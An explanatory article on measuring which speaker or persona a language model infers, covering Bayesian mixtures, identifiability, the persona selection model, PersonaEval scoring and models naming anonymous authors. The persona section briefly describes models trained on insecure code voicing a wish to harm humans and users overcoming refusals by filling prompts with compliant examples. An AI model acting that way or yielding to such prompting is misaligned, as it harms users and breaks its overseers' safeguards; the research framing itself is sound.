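# Measuring which speakers and characters a language model has in mind

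## What a distribution over speakers is

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. It learns to do this from a large collection of writing by many people, and the same words often continue differently depending on who wrote them. For example, "We need to talk about your results" is followed by different text in a letter from a hospital than in a letter from a school. A distribution over speakers is a set of probabilities, adding up to 1, for who is producing a given text. The speaker is whoever the text presents as producing its words, whether a real author, a fictional character or an AI assistant.

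According to one theory, language models have such a distribution and update it as they process text. If the theory is right, it matters for how AI assistants will behave, because the assistant is one of the characters a model can produce. Researchers can't observe the distribution directly, so they have to estimate it.

### How a model produces text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how this produces text. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process with the longer sequence. Researchers call this process sampling, and they call the text it adds to the given passage a continuation. Two runs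 from the same passage can give different continuations. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the draws favour likely tokens. The model first computes a score s(w) for each token w. At temperature T, in the formula that the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture teaches, the probability of w is

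P_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ_w′ exp(s(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over every token w′ in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities as they are. Suppose those are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three tokens. At a temperature of 0.5 they sharpen to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. High settings let in rare tokens, and the text can soon fall apart. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, print a sample from the model Mistral-7B at temperature 3 that opens with a professor on the telephone and loses its thread by the second sentence. Temperature acts on the finished token probabilities, after any information about the speaker has already gone into them.

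Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across a collection of documents. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the usual term, base model, for a model that has gone through only this phase. In post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it so that the assistant's replies become more helpful and accurate. The post-trained model still continues a document, but the document is now a transcript, and the model fills in the assistant's turns.

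### Why prediction might require guessing the speaker

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, considers a sentence that starts by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with that opinion would believe. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then influence the text they generate. To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia in which a third of the authors believe one list of propositions, a third believe a different list, and a third believe everything on both, even where the lists contradict each other. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and then sampled new ones: 31% fitted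 the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A simple classifier, given the network's internal state at the fifth token, identified the author type 98% of the time. That may be close to the best possible accuracy. If each token is one proposition and the two lists are equally long with nothing in common, an author who believes both will still draw the first five propositions from a single list one time in sixteen, which limits a perfect classifier to 47 out of 48, or about 98%. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first author type, it generated that type's propositions 89% of the time. Andreas acknowledges that real models are messier and can contradict themselves within a single document.

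The pseudonymous writer janus circulated a related idea in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues build on it. In their terms, the model together with the sampling procedure is a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the simulator has none. Shanahan and colleagues describe the simulator as maintaining a distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one in advance. This distribution narrows as a dialogue goes on, which they illustrate with the game of twenty questions. They aim to describe behaviour, and take no position on whether anything inside the network represents those characters.

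The mathematics comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which studies how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. For example, given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives its highest probability to "Polish". The paper proposes that every training document has a hidden concept behind it, such as the usual pattern of an encyclopedia biography, and that a model has to infer this concept to predict the document. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes this as the first Bayesian explanation. For text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states, Xie and colleagues proved that each added example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept,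 relative to the right one, by a factor that is below 1 on average, so this weight shrinks exponentially. The proof requires the concepts to predict sufficiently different text, because a prompt that strings unrelated examples together is an unnatural document, which adds noise. In experiments on artificial data with five concepts, small models became more accurate as examples were added. This improvement disappeared when the training data contained only one concept, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. If the hidden concept is the speaker, the same theory describes how a model could work out who is talking.

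### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, writing for the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, apply this reasoning to AI assistants. They use *persona* to mean the pattern of style, beliefs and behaviour that a model associates with a speaker or kind of speaker. They state *the persona selection model* in four steps. First, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, which already includes rival hypotheses about the assistant character, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, post-training works like evidence. Training the model to give a certain reply adds weight to the hypotheses under which the assistant would give that reply and reduces the weight of the others. Third, the result is a new distribution over assistant personas, not one fixed character. Fourth, the traits of the persona that appears largely determine how the AI system behaves.

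In one example, models post-trained to write insecure code then expressed a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations. The persona account makes this less surprising, because someone who plants security holes unasked is more likely than most people to be malicious. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the same code is no longer evidence of malice, and the broad change in behaviour does not occur.

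On this account, training changes the probabilities that a model brings to every conversation, and the text of a conversation changes them further for that conversation only. Marks and colleagues use this second effect to explain why a user can sometimes overcome an assistant's refusals by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. In their view, the examples give the model overwhelming evidence about which assistant is speaking. Most of the measurements in later sections concern this second effect, where only the text changes and the model stays fixed.

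In *The persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas account for everything an assistant does. They note that post-trained models sometimes drop the assistant character and write like a base model. They also discuss a stricter view, that post-training only reweights hypotheses the base model already had, and call it "somewhat too strong" for the evidence.

### The mixture formula and Bayes' rule

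*R$^2$A* (2026), a paper on training models to adopt useful personas, writes the theory as an average over personas with two factors: how probable each persona is in the present context, and what the model would do under that persona. For a finite list of speakers, the average is the mixture formula:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|x,c) p(c|x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token or longer continuation, and c is one candidate speaker. Σ_c means adding up the terms for every speaker in the candidate set, which the experimenter chooses. The vertical bar means "given", so p(y|x,c) is the probability of y after x if c is the speaker, p(c|x) is the probability that c is the speaker given the text, and p(y|x) is the overall prediction. Xie and colleagues use the same equation with concepts as c and an integral in place of the sum.

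The weights p(c|x) come from Bayes' rule:

p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c) / Σ_c′ p(x|c′) p(c′)

The prior, p(c), is the probability of speaker c before seeing the text. The likelihood, p(x|c), is the probability that c would produce exactly the text x. The posterior, p(c|x), is the probability of c given that text. The denominator sums over every candidate speaker c′ so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

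In this example, the text is "Take two every four hours, and call me if the fever has not broken by morning," and the candidate speakers are a doctor, a parent and a pharmacist. All the numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0100 | 20/27 ≈ 0.741 |
| Parent | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 3/27 ≈ 0.111 |
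| Pharmacist | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 | 4/27 ≈ 0.148 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.0135, and dividing each one by that total gives the posterior. The parent has a higher prior than the pharmacist but a lower posterior, because the pharmacist is twice as likely as the parent to say these words. A real sentence of this length would have a far smaller probability under any speaker, but only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so multiplying all three by the same number leaves the posterior unchanged. The choice of candidates matters much more. The text could equally come from a nurse, who isn't one of the candidates, so the doctor's 0.741 means only that the doctor is the most probable of these three.

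Dividing a candidate's likelihood by the total, 0.0135, gives the factor by which the text multiplies that candidate's probability. This ratio is 1.48 for the doctor, 0.37 for the parent and 0.74 for the pharmacist. *PICLe* (2024), a method for steering a model towards a chosen persona, ranks example texts by a ratio of this form. The numerator is the text's likelihood under a copy of the model trained further on the persona, and the denominator is its likelihood under the original model.

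Suppose the model now continues the text, and let y be the word "Love", as in the sign-off to a note. A parent would write it next with probability 0.30, and each of the other two speakers with probability 0.01. The mixture formula gives (20/27 × 0.01) + (3/27 × 0.30) + (4/27 × 0.01), or about 0.042. Nearly four fifths of that comes from the parent, although the parent was the least probable speaker. If the program draws "Love", the word joins the text, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of the parent from 0.111 to 0.79. Sampling can therefore help settle a question about the speaker that the original text left open. Andreas observes that in real models, too, information about the speaker enters the text gradually, with each token drawn.

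### From a hypothesis to a measurement

The arithmetic is not in dispute, but it is a hypothesis that a language model contains anything corresponding to p(c|x). There is a good reason to expect that it does. If text is produced by choosing a hidden source at random and then having that source write, the predictor with the lowest average error is exactly the Bayesian mixture, so training pushes a model towards it. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) calls the general idea the latent posterior model and reports that it is a good approximation in synthetic settings, such as fitting a line to examples in the prompt.

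Ordinary text does not come with a clear list of sources, though, and real training stops short of the lowest possible error. Researchers also disagree about whether models update as Bayes' rule requires (reviewed in *AutoElicit*, 2024). Even a model whose predictions matched the mixture formula exactly might not store the formula's weights anywhere. The theorem of Xie and colleagues concerns output probabilities, which a network could compute in another way. The posterior could therefore describe a model's behavior well without being a quantity inside the model.

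Researchers test the hypothesis with readouts, which are procedures that estimate p(c|x) from a model's output or its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). They can ask the model who is speaking and have it write a probability for each candidate, called a verbalized probability. They can add a phrase such as "The speaker is a" after the text and compare the probabilities of "doctor", "parent" and "pharmacist" as the next token, called label probabilities. They can sample many continuations, identify the character speaking in each, and count how often each candidate appears. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the speaker from the model's activations.

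## Why next-word predictions do not reveal the speakers behind them

A single next-token prediction doesn't contain enough information to identify the speakers behind it, because many different sets of speakers give the same total in the mixture formula. The simplest readout, which would work backwards from a model's next-token probabilities to the speakers, therefore can't rely on a single prediction.

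### Two stubborn speakers and one coin

Suppose the text is a questionnaire with only "yes" or "no" answers. In one case, the speaker is equally likely to be someone who always says yes or someone who always says no. In the other, there is only one possible speaker, who tosses a fair coin for each answer. The probability that the first answer is yes is 0.5 in both cases, so nobody can tell from that number alone which case produced it.

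A second answer distinguishes the two cases. With the two stubborn speakers, the first two answers agree with probability 1. With the coin-tosser, they agree with probability 0.5. Ten answers all agree with probability 1 in the first case and 2 × (1/2)^10 = 1/512 in the second. The model's predictions differ once it has read an answer. After one "yes", the probability of another is 1 for the stubborn pair and still 0.5 for the coin-tosser. The answers have to come from the same continuation, because fresh runs from the blank questionnaire begin with "yes" half the time in both cases. The branching test, described later, is designed to overcome this limitation.

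*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters of a coin. One believes that each toss independently lands heads with probability 2/3. The other believes that the coin always lands on the same side, which is heads with probability 2/3. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss, but the first gives three tails in a row a probability of 1/27, while the second gives it 1/3. Wen and colleagues call a forecast of one outcome a marginal prediction and a forecast of several outcomes together a joint prediction. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the distinction to an image with two equally probable labels, where only a joint prediction shows whether more information would resolve the uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) separates the same two kinds of uncertainty in a group of classifiers, whose members may all be unsure or may each be certain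 but disagree with one another.

Speakers who never vary their answers are the easiest to tell apart. When some speakers vary, two different pairs can give the same probabilities for the first two answers. In one pair, each speaker has a prior of 0.5, and they say yes with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. In the other, a speaker with a prior of 0.2 always says yes, and a speaker with a prior of 0.8 says yes with probability 0.375. Both pairs give 0.5 for a first yes, 0.3125 for two yeses, 0.3125 for two noes and 0.375 for one of each. Their predictions differ only once a third answer is included, when the probability of three yeses in a row is about 0.219 for the first pair and 0.242 for the second.

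*Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018), a statistics survey, states that if each speaker has a fixed chance of saying yes, N answers per text can identify at most (N + 1)/2 speakers. In its simulation of two groups with yes-rates of 27% and 82%, five answers from each of 100 respondents gave estimates close to the true rates. With two answers from each of 250 respondents, also 500 answers in total, the estimates spread along a curve of wrong solutions that fit the data equally well, and collecting more respondents would not have helped. *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali, 2018) extends the threshold to questions with more than two possible answers. In the worst case, identifying K groups takes 2K − 1 questions on which the groups differ, so 50 speakers would take 99. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models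 with many observed variables* (2008) proves that, given enough yes-or-no questions, cases where the groups cannot be identified are rare.

All these results assume that a speaker's answers are independent of each other, which the words of a real text are not.

### What long continuations leave open

Even an unlimited number of answers cannot distinguish the two stubborn speakers from a single character whose mood is either agreeable or contrary, with equal probability, and stays the same for the whole questionnaire. The agreeable mood always produces yes and the contrary mood always produces no. Every possible sequence of answers, of any length, has the same probability in both cases, because the mixture formula has the same two terms under different names. The predictions show that something hidden takes one of two values and keeps it, but the experimenter chooses whether to call it a character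 or a mood.

A mood that can change partway through leads to different predictions. If it has a 10% chance of flipping before each new answer, two successive answers agree with probability 0.9, and ten all agree with probability 0.9^9, or about 0.39. But two speakers who switch at the same rate would produce the same figures.

*Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) reviews personality research showing that most variation in trait-related behaviour is within the same person from one occasion to the next, rather than between people. One cited study of Reddit posts put the within-person share at about 72 to 74%, including measurement noise. Harry and Feng divide behaviour into stable traits, an identity that the situation brings out (such as employee or parent), and the situation itself. A method that sorts continuations by how the speaker behaves could therefore split one realistic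 person into several.

The same ambiguity affects AI assistants, because the distribution over assistant personas in *the persona selection model* could equally describe one assistant whose behavior varies. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss what would count as one individual if language models have anything like minds. They consider the model as it runs in one conversation and two options based on personas, among others. They accept that there may be no clearly correct way to count.

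### How the candidate set changes the answer

An experimenter also decides which speakers to list and how finely to divide them. The table keeps the model and the text fixed and changes only the list. The text is the earlier invented example, "Take two every four hours, and call me if the fever has not broken by morning".

| Candidate set | Posterior | Most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, parent, pharmacist | 0.741, 0.111, 0.148 | Doctor |
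| Health professional, parent | 0.889, 0.111 | Health professional |
| Ten named doctors, parent, pharmacist | 0.074 for each doctor, 0.111, 0.148 | Pharmacist |
| Doctor, parent, pharmacist, none of these | 0.645, 0.097, 0.129, 0.129 | Doctor |

The third row assumes that the ten doctors are equally likely to be the speaker and equally likely to say these words. Each doctor is then less probable than the parent, although the probability that some doctor is speaking is unchanged. Overall uncertainty also rises when measured by entropy, which is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the speaker. It is 1.1 in the first row and 3.5 in the third. A finding that a model is "uncertain about the speaker" therefore means little without the list of possible speakers.

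The last row gives "none of these" a prior of 0.2 and a likelihood of 0.008. The doctor remains five times as probable as the pharmacist, but both lose probability to the new option. This option allows for an unlisted speaker such as the nurse, but the experimenter has to estimate how probable the text is under an unspecified speaker, and that estimate depends on which speakers they imagine in the category.

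Traits cause a different problem because they can overlap. A doctor can also be impatient, but Bayes' rule, as used here, needs candidates that exclude one another. An experimenter can ask about each trait separately, which loses any connection between traits, or list every combination, which for ten yes-or-no traits means 1,024 candidates. There may also be no natural list of candidates. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) represents several hundred roles as points in a space of model activations, and finds that between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, account for 70% of the variation among them. If personas vary continuously, any list of characters divides that space at boundaries the experimenter chose.

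A list of candidates can also miss the division that matters. *Mixtures of Experts Models* fits a mixture to yearly records of marijuana use among teenagers and finds two groups of similar size. In one, teenagers who had never used the drug mostly continued to abstain. In the other, the chance that such teenagers would abstain for another year fell to 45% by the end of the study. Gender did not predict which group a teenager belonged to, so a researcher who had offered only "boy" and "girl" as candidates would have obtained valid probabilities but missed the two groups.

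### Every distribution has many decompositions

Cleo Nardo (2023) raises a broader objection in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, called the preferred decomposition problem. Every language model can be described as a mixture of text-producing processes, because two trivial mixtures are always available. One has a single component, the model itself, with weight 1. The other has a component for every possible text, which produces that text with certainty and is weighted by the probability the model gives it. Both satisfy the mixture formula and obey Bayes' rule, since in the second mixture each new token eliminates the texts that don't match. Finding that a model's predictions fit some mixture, with weights that update correctly, is therefore not evidence that the model distinguishes between speakers.

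Many other decompositions exist between the two extremes. Cleo Nardo imagines a model that continues a report of 100 coin tosses and gives extra probability to two particular sequences. This could be a mixture of a fair coin and two biased ones, or a single odd coin that behaves fairly about 90% of the time. *Nonparametric Statistical Inference and Imputation for Incomplete Categorical Data* (2017) cites a proof that any joint distribution over a set of categories is a finite mixture of components within which the variables are independent. The paper's method fills in missing data, which requires only the overall distribution, so it doesn't matter which decomposition the algorithm finds. It would matter to someone trying to identify the speakers, who needs the decomposition itself.

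The number of groups found in real data can depend on the analyst's assumptions. *Mixtures of Experts Models* describes a poll in which 1,083 Irish voters ranked the candidates for president in 1997. Analysts fitted four types of mixture, which differed in how they used information such as a voter's age. The best versions of the four types had four, three, three and one voting blocs. The four-bloc version did best on a standard score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, but the analysts compared only these four types.

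Statisticians have long warned against treating such components as discoveries. In 1984, Brian Everitt complained that investigators name their hidden factors and then imply that these "have a reality of their own" (quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*, 2010). He still thought hidden variables could be extremely helpful for stating a theory.

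### Components that carry over to new texts

One pragmatic reply is to prefer whichever decomposition helps people predict the model. If a model writes a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero, and historians of the late Roman Republic are best at predicting its next words, it is useful to say the model is simulating Caesar and Cicero. Cleo Nardo accepts this as true but expects a better answer to come from objective structure in the model, and leaves that answer for later work.

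A stricter reply asks for components that stay the same across texts and predict behaviour that nobody used to find them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, provide mathematics for part of this requirement. They consider two forecasters who make identical predictions but may explain them with different latent variables, meaning quantities that nobody observes directly. They divide the observations into parts, such as the two halves of a text, and state two conditions on a latent variable:

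- **Mediation:** given the value of the variable, the parts are independent of each other.
- **Redundancy:** each part is enough, on its own, to work out the value of the variable.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that a variable meeting both conditions is a function of any other variable that satisfies mediation. Any hidden variable the second forecaster uses to explain how the parts are related therefore determines the first forecaster's variable. They also prove that only variables meeting both conditions have this guarantee, and that the guarantee holds approximately when the conditions are approximately met.

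In the stubborn-speaker example, with one answer in each part, the speaker's identity satisfies both conditions. It satisfies redundancy because each answer reveals the speaker, and mediation because once the speaker is known, neither answer gives any more information about the other. For the speakers with yes-rates of 0.25 and 0.75, a single answer doesn't identify the speaker reliably enough for redundancy, but with 100 answers in each half, the majority almost always does. The conditions also exclude the trivial mixtures for most kinds of text. Treating the model as one speaker violates mediation, because the halves of a text remain related in ways that the variable doesn't explain. Having one component per text violates redundancy, because the first half of a text rarely determines the second.

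Real writing meets the conditions less well. Two halves of a doctor's letter share a subject, a language and a format, so they are not independent even given the speaker's identity. A weaker theorem in the same paper still applies. If each half is enough on its own to show that the writer is a doctor, then any variable that fully explains the connection between the halves must contain that information. A short prompt can leave the writer's identity open, and the posterior is then a probability for something that a longer text would settle. However, the theorems don't show what the variable represents, because a lasting mood would pass the same tests as a speaker's identity.

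Some of the evidence on predicting new behaviour is experimental. *The persona selection model* describes a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names, and which then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. A component for nineteenth-century writers would explain why training on bird names affected the answer about states, while a mixture with one component per text gives no reason to expect that effect. *The Assistant Axis* found nearly identical main dimensions in the base and post-trained versions of the model Gemma 2 27B, which is some sign of stability across training, although both analyses used text that the post-trained version had written. Results like these favour decompositions into something like personas, but they do not establish how much weight each component has for a given text.

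### Defining a persona as a latent variable

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of a persona. *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026) lists a good mathematical framing of personas among the field's open questions. A commenter on the post proposes starting from the distinct processes that generated the training text, where two processes are distinct if telling them apart makes the text easier to predict. This ties personas to something measurable, but it is so broad that, by the commenter's own account, "academic paper" and some automated processes count as personas. Better prediction also can't be the only criterion, because finer divisions keep improving it until every text has its own process.

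Warncke and colleagues also consider a model trained on assistant replies from two teams. The model has to infer which team's persona it is producing, so the latent variable is the source of the data. This definition is convenient for testing because an experimenter can know the correct source, but one team's replies may come from many writers with little in common.

Other proposals divide the variable into parts to separate passing states from lasting traits. *V-VAE* (2025), a method for making chatbots sound more human, divides its persona variable into talking style, interaction patterns (such as nicknames and how close the speakers are) and personal attributes. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that a simulation built on fixed personas cannot reproduce how a particular person responds to a particular situation. Their design adds an identity state that can change. In their tests,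 it came closer than fixed personas to matching how much real people vary, but both captured almost none of the variation specific to individuals.

The variable may not correspond to a speaker. Cleo Nardo points out that each component in the mixture has to produce the whole text, including every character and the relations between them, and calls such a component a premise. In a dialogue between Caesar and Cicero, a single premise contains both men. The probability of one speaker is then the sum of the probabilities of all the premises in which that speaker produces the words in question, so it can stay the same while the probabilities of the individual premises change.

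*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views of what a model does when it takes on a persona: it has the persona's mental states, it simulates the persona, or it generates a fictional character. The mixture formula is compatible with all three. The paper defends the third view and recommends that researchers separate properties of the model from properties of its characters. Uncertainty about who is speaking is a property of the model, since a doctor in a story normally has no doubt about being a doctor.

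## Asking the model who is speaking

Asking a model who produced a text works with any chatbot, because it needs neither token probabilities nor activations. The answer can be wrong, and even a correct answer can differ from the distribution over speakers that shapes the model's continuations. Comparing answers with the true speaker doesn't detect this mismatch.

### The prompt and the list of candidates

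The prompt in *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has most of the usual parts. It shows two turns of a dialogue and names only the first speaker. It then lists four candidates for the second speaker, with a profile of each, in random order in case the model favours a particular position in the list. The model reasons step by step, then gives the probability that each candidate spoke the second turn, in a format that a program can read. The probabilities must add up to 1.

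If the numbers didn't have to add up to 1, a model could rate the doctor 0.8 and the pharmacist 0.6, which would measure how well each candidate fits rather than how probable each is. The PersonaEval prompt partly preserves this confusion, because it requests a Bayesian probability distribution but defines a higher number as meaning that the reply "aligns better with that candidate". That definition is closer to a likelihood than a posterior, and a model that followed it literally would ignore the priors. Stated probabilities can also be incoherent in other ways, even when they add up to 1.

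An experimenter can also ask who wrote a text without giving the model a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a text and asked for one name and a confidence between 0 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a review in *Nature Sustainability* to the researcher Caspar Kaiser, with a confidence of 0.27. The remaining 0.73 was for people it didn't name, so an open question usually gives the probability of only one candidate.

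Identifying a writer is easier when the model has a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the text of 2,000 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. It correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them without a list and for 76% when the prompt included the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. Some reviewers had opted out of that list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

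A second run can give a different result because the model samples its reasoning and its answer. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 five times for the username behind each of 1,240 Reddit comments. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it gave the same name in all five runs for only a third of the comments. It was right every time on 25% of them and wrong every time on 63%, so most of the changes were from one wrong name to another. In PersonaEval, Zhou and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over three or five runs barely improved accuracy.

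### Scoring the answers

Accuracy is the share of texts for which the true speaker gets the highest probability. It ignores the rest of the answer. The Brier score uses every probability, and for one text it is

B = Σ_c (p_c − o_c)²

where p_c is the stated probability of candidate c, and o_c is 1 for the true speaker and 0 for everyone else. A perfect answer scores 0 and complete certainty in a wrong candidate scores 2.

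In one PersonaEval dialogue, Harry Potter complains about a rival, and an unnamed friend replies that Harry is getting obsessed. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 0.75, Ginny 0.15, Ron 0.10 and Harry 0. The speaker was Ron, so the score is 0.75² + 0.15² + (0.10 − 1)² + 0² = 1.395. A probability of 0.25 for each candidate would have scored 0.75. Some researchers divide the score by the number of candidates, which would make these two scores 0.349 and 0.1875.

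Expected calibration error compares confidence with results over many texts. In its usual form, the experimenter groups the answers by the probability of the top candidate, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 on 60 texts and is right on 48 of them, an accuracy of 0.8. It gives a confidence of 0.5 on another 40 texts and is right on 18, an accuracy of 0.45. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

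A model can have a low calibration error even if its answers are uninformative. Suppose it ignores the text, always gives four candidates a probability of 0.25 each, and picks its top choice at random. It will be right a quarter of the time, so its calibration error over many texts will be close to zero. Its Brier score will be 0.75 on every text, and a model that uses the evidence well can get a lower, better score.

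### PersonaEval

PersonaEval contains 28,565 dialogues. Of these, 26,208 come from 771 English novels, 1,658 from Chinese screenplays, and 699 from a series of videos in which experts explain a subject to five kinds of listener, from a child to a fellow expert. Each dialogue has four candidate speakers, except those from the videos, which have five, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. For the novels and screenplays, Zhou and colleagues used software that compares texts by meaning to choose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the true speaker's.

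The table gives results for seven of the 19 models, all as percentages. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | True speaker in top two | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 33.4 | 71.6 | 21.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen-max | 36.1 | 77.7 | 28.7 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o | 40.9 | 83.2 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2 | 91.3 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0 | 91.2 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
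| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8 | 90.0 | 14.9 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 92.6 | 4.9 | 10.5 |

All 19 models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published PersonaEval results for 2026 models, but the table is still useful for comparing the measures. DeepSeek-R1 named the right speaker more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its probabilities scored worse on both of the other measures. The Brier scores appear to be averages per candidate. If so, giving every candidate the same probability would score about 18.7. GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-max did worse than that, even though both beat random guessing on accuracy.

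Zhou and colleagues chose their dialogues in a way that lowers all the accuracy figures. They started with more than 110,000 and removed those with very short replies. They then discarded every dialogue in which Qwen-max gave the true speaker a probability above 50%, because many of the original dialogues were trivial. Qwen-max's 36.1% is therefore its accuracy on questions it had already found hard. If the 110,000 were counted after the short replies were removed, this filter discarded about 74% of them, and Qwen-max's accuracy on the whole pool would have been about 83%. Other models would probably have scored higher on the whole pool too, by an unknown amount. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is best seen as a set of hard cases for Qwen models and similar models.

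The filter also distorts calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 dialogues and is right on 90. Discarding every dialogue in which it gave the true speaker more than 0.5 leaves only the ten mistakes, so the model looks severely overconfident. Qwen-max has the highest calibration error of all 19 models, as this effect would predict. The filter also inflates the error of any model that tends to make the same mistakes as Qwen-max. Zhou and colleagues interpret the relatively low errors of some models as a sign of appropriate uncertainty, but these figures can't be generalized to ordinary dialogue.

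The human score of 90.8% comes from a different selection of questions. Twenty volunteers, half undergraduates and half doctoral students, each answered 50 questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence, and their scores ranged from 82% to 98%. Zhou and colleagues call this a conservative comparison because the questions were hard for a strong model. However, questions that a model gets wrong may be easy for people, and choosing the model's most confident errors could favour such questions. People clearly outperformed DeepSeek-R1 on its own mistakes, but the 22-point gap between people and Gemini 2.5 Pro is between scores on different sets of questions.

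People don't always do well at this kind of task. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026) tests whether a generated dialogue reflects its intended speaker by asking a judge to match the speaker's turns to one of three biographies. It uses a model as the judge because earlier studies found that people were poor at this matching. The PersonaEval volunteers had an advantage because many probably already knew characters such as Harry Potter and Tom Sawyer.

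Some of the lists in PersonaEval also name the same character twice, which breaks the rule that candidates must be mutually exclusive. One list offers both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn", and DeepSeek-V3 gave each 0.5, but the speaker was Tom Sawyer. Another contains both "Tywin Lannister" and "Lord Tywin Lannister" and marks the first as correct, although the accompanying explanation argues that only Tyrion Lannister fits.

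### Naming authors from unpublished passages

In spring 2026, several writers tested whether models could identify them without a list of candidates. The journalist Kelsey Piper described her tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. She gave the newly released Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished column about a foreign television series, and it named her as the likeliest author. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Opus 4.7 also named Piper from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel. To rule out information from her account, Piper repeated the test through Anthropic's programming interface and had a friend run it on another computer.

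Other writers got similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers replicated the finding with part of his 2019 book. That is weaker evidence, since the model could have memorized the book in training. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark of this ability, includes controls for memorization. In Järviniemi's *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, the model named Olli Järviniemi on about half of its attempts at the same short prompt. The task became trivial when the model had to choose from a list of about 20 Finns.

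Opus 4.7 failed on Piper's friends who had published little under their own names, but some of its wrong answers were informative. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it guessed two other members of the channel, both close friends of the messages' author. The model seems to have recognised the social circle without having the right name available. This counts as a complete failure if only names are accepted. *Truesight* also proposes asking about an author's native language, region or education, which could capture such partial knowledge.

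Two readers of Piper's article raised a different concern, about the prior in Bayes' rule. One suggested that the model had learned from its training data that Piper often plays this guessing game, and so assigned her a high probability before reading the passage. The other found that the model kept guessing writers listed in the reader's account settings, and that it repeatedly named Piper after the reader deleted the list. A model with a strong prior for Piper would pass every test in which she is the author. Testing for this requires texts by many people, including some who barely appear in the model's training data.

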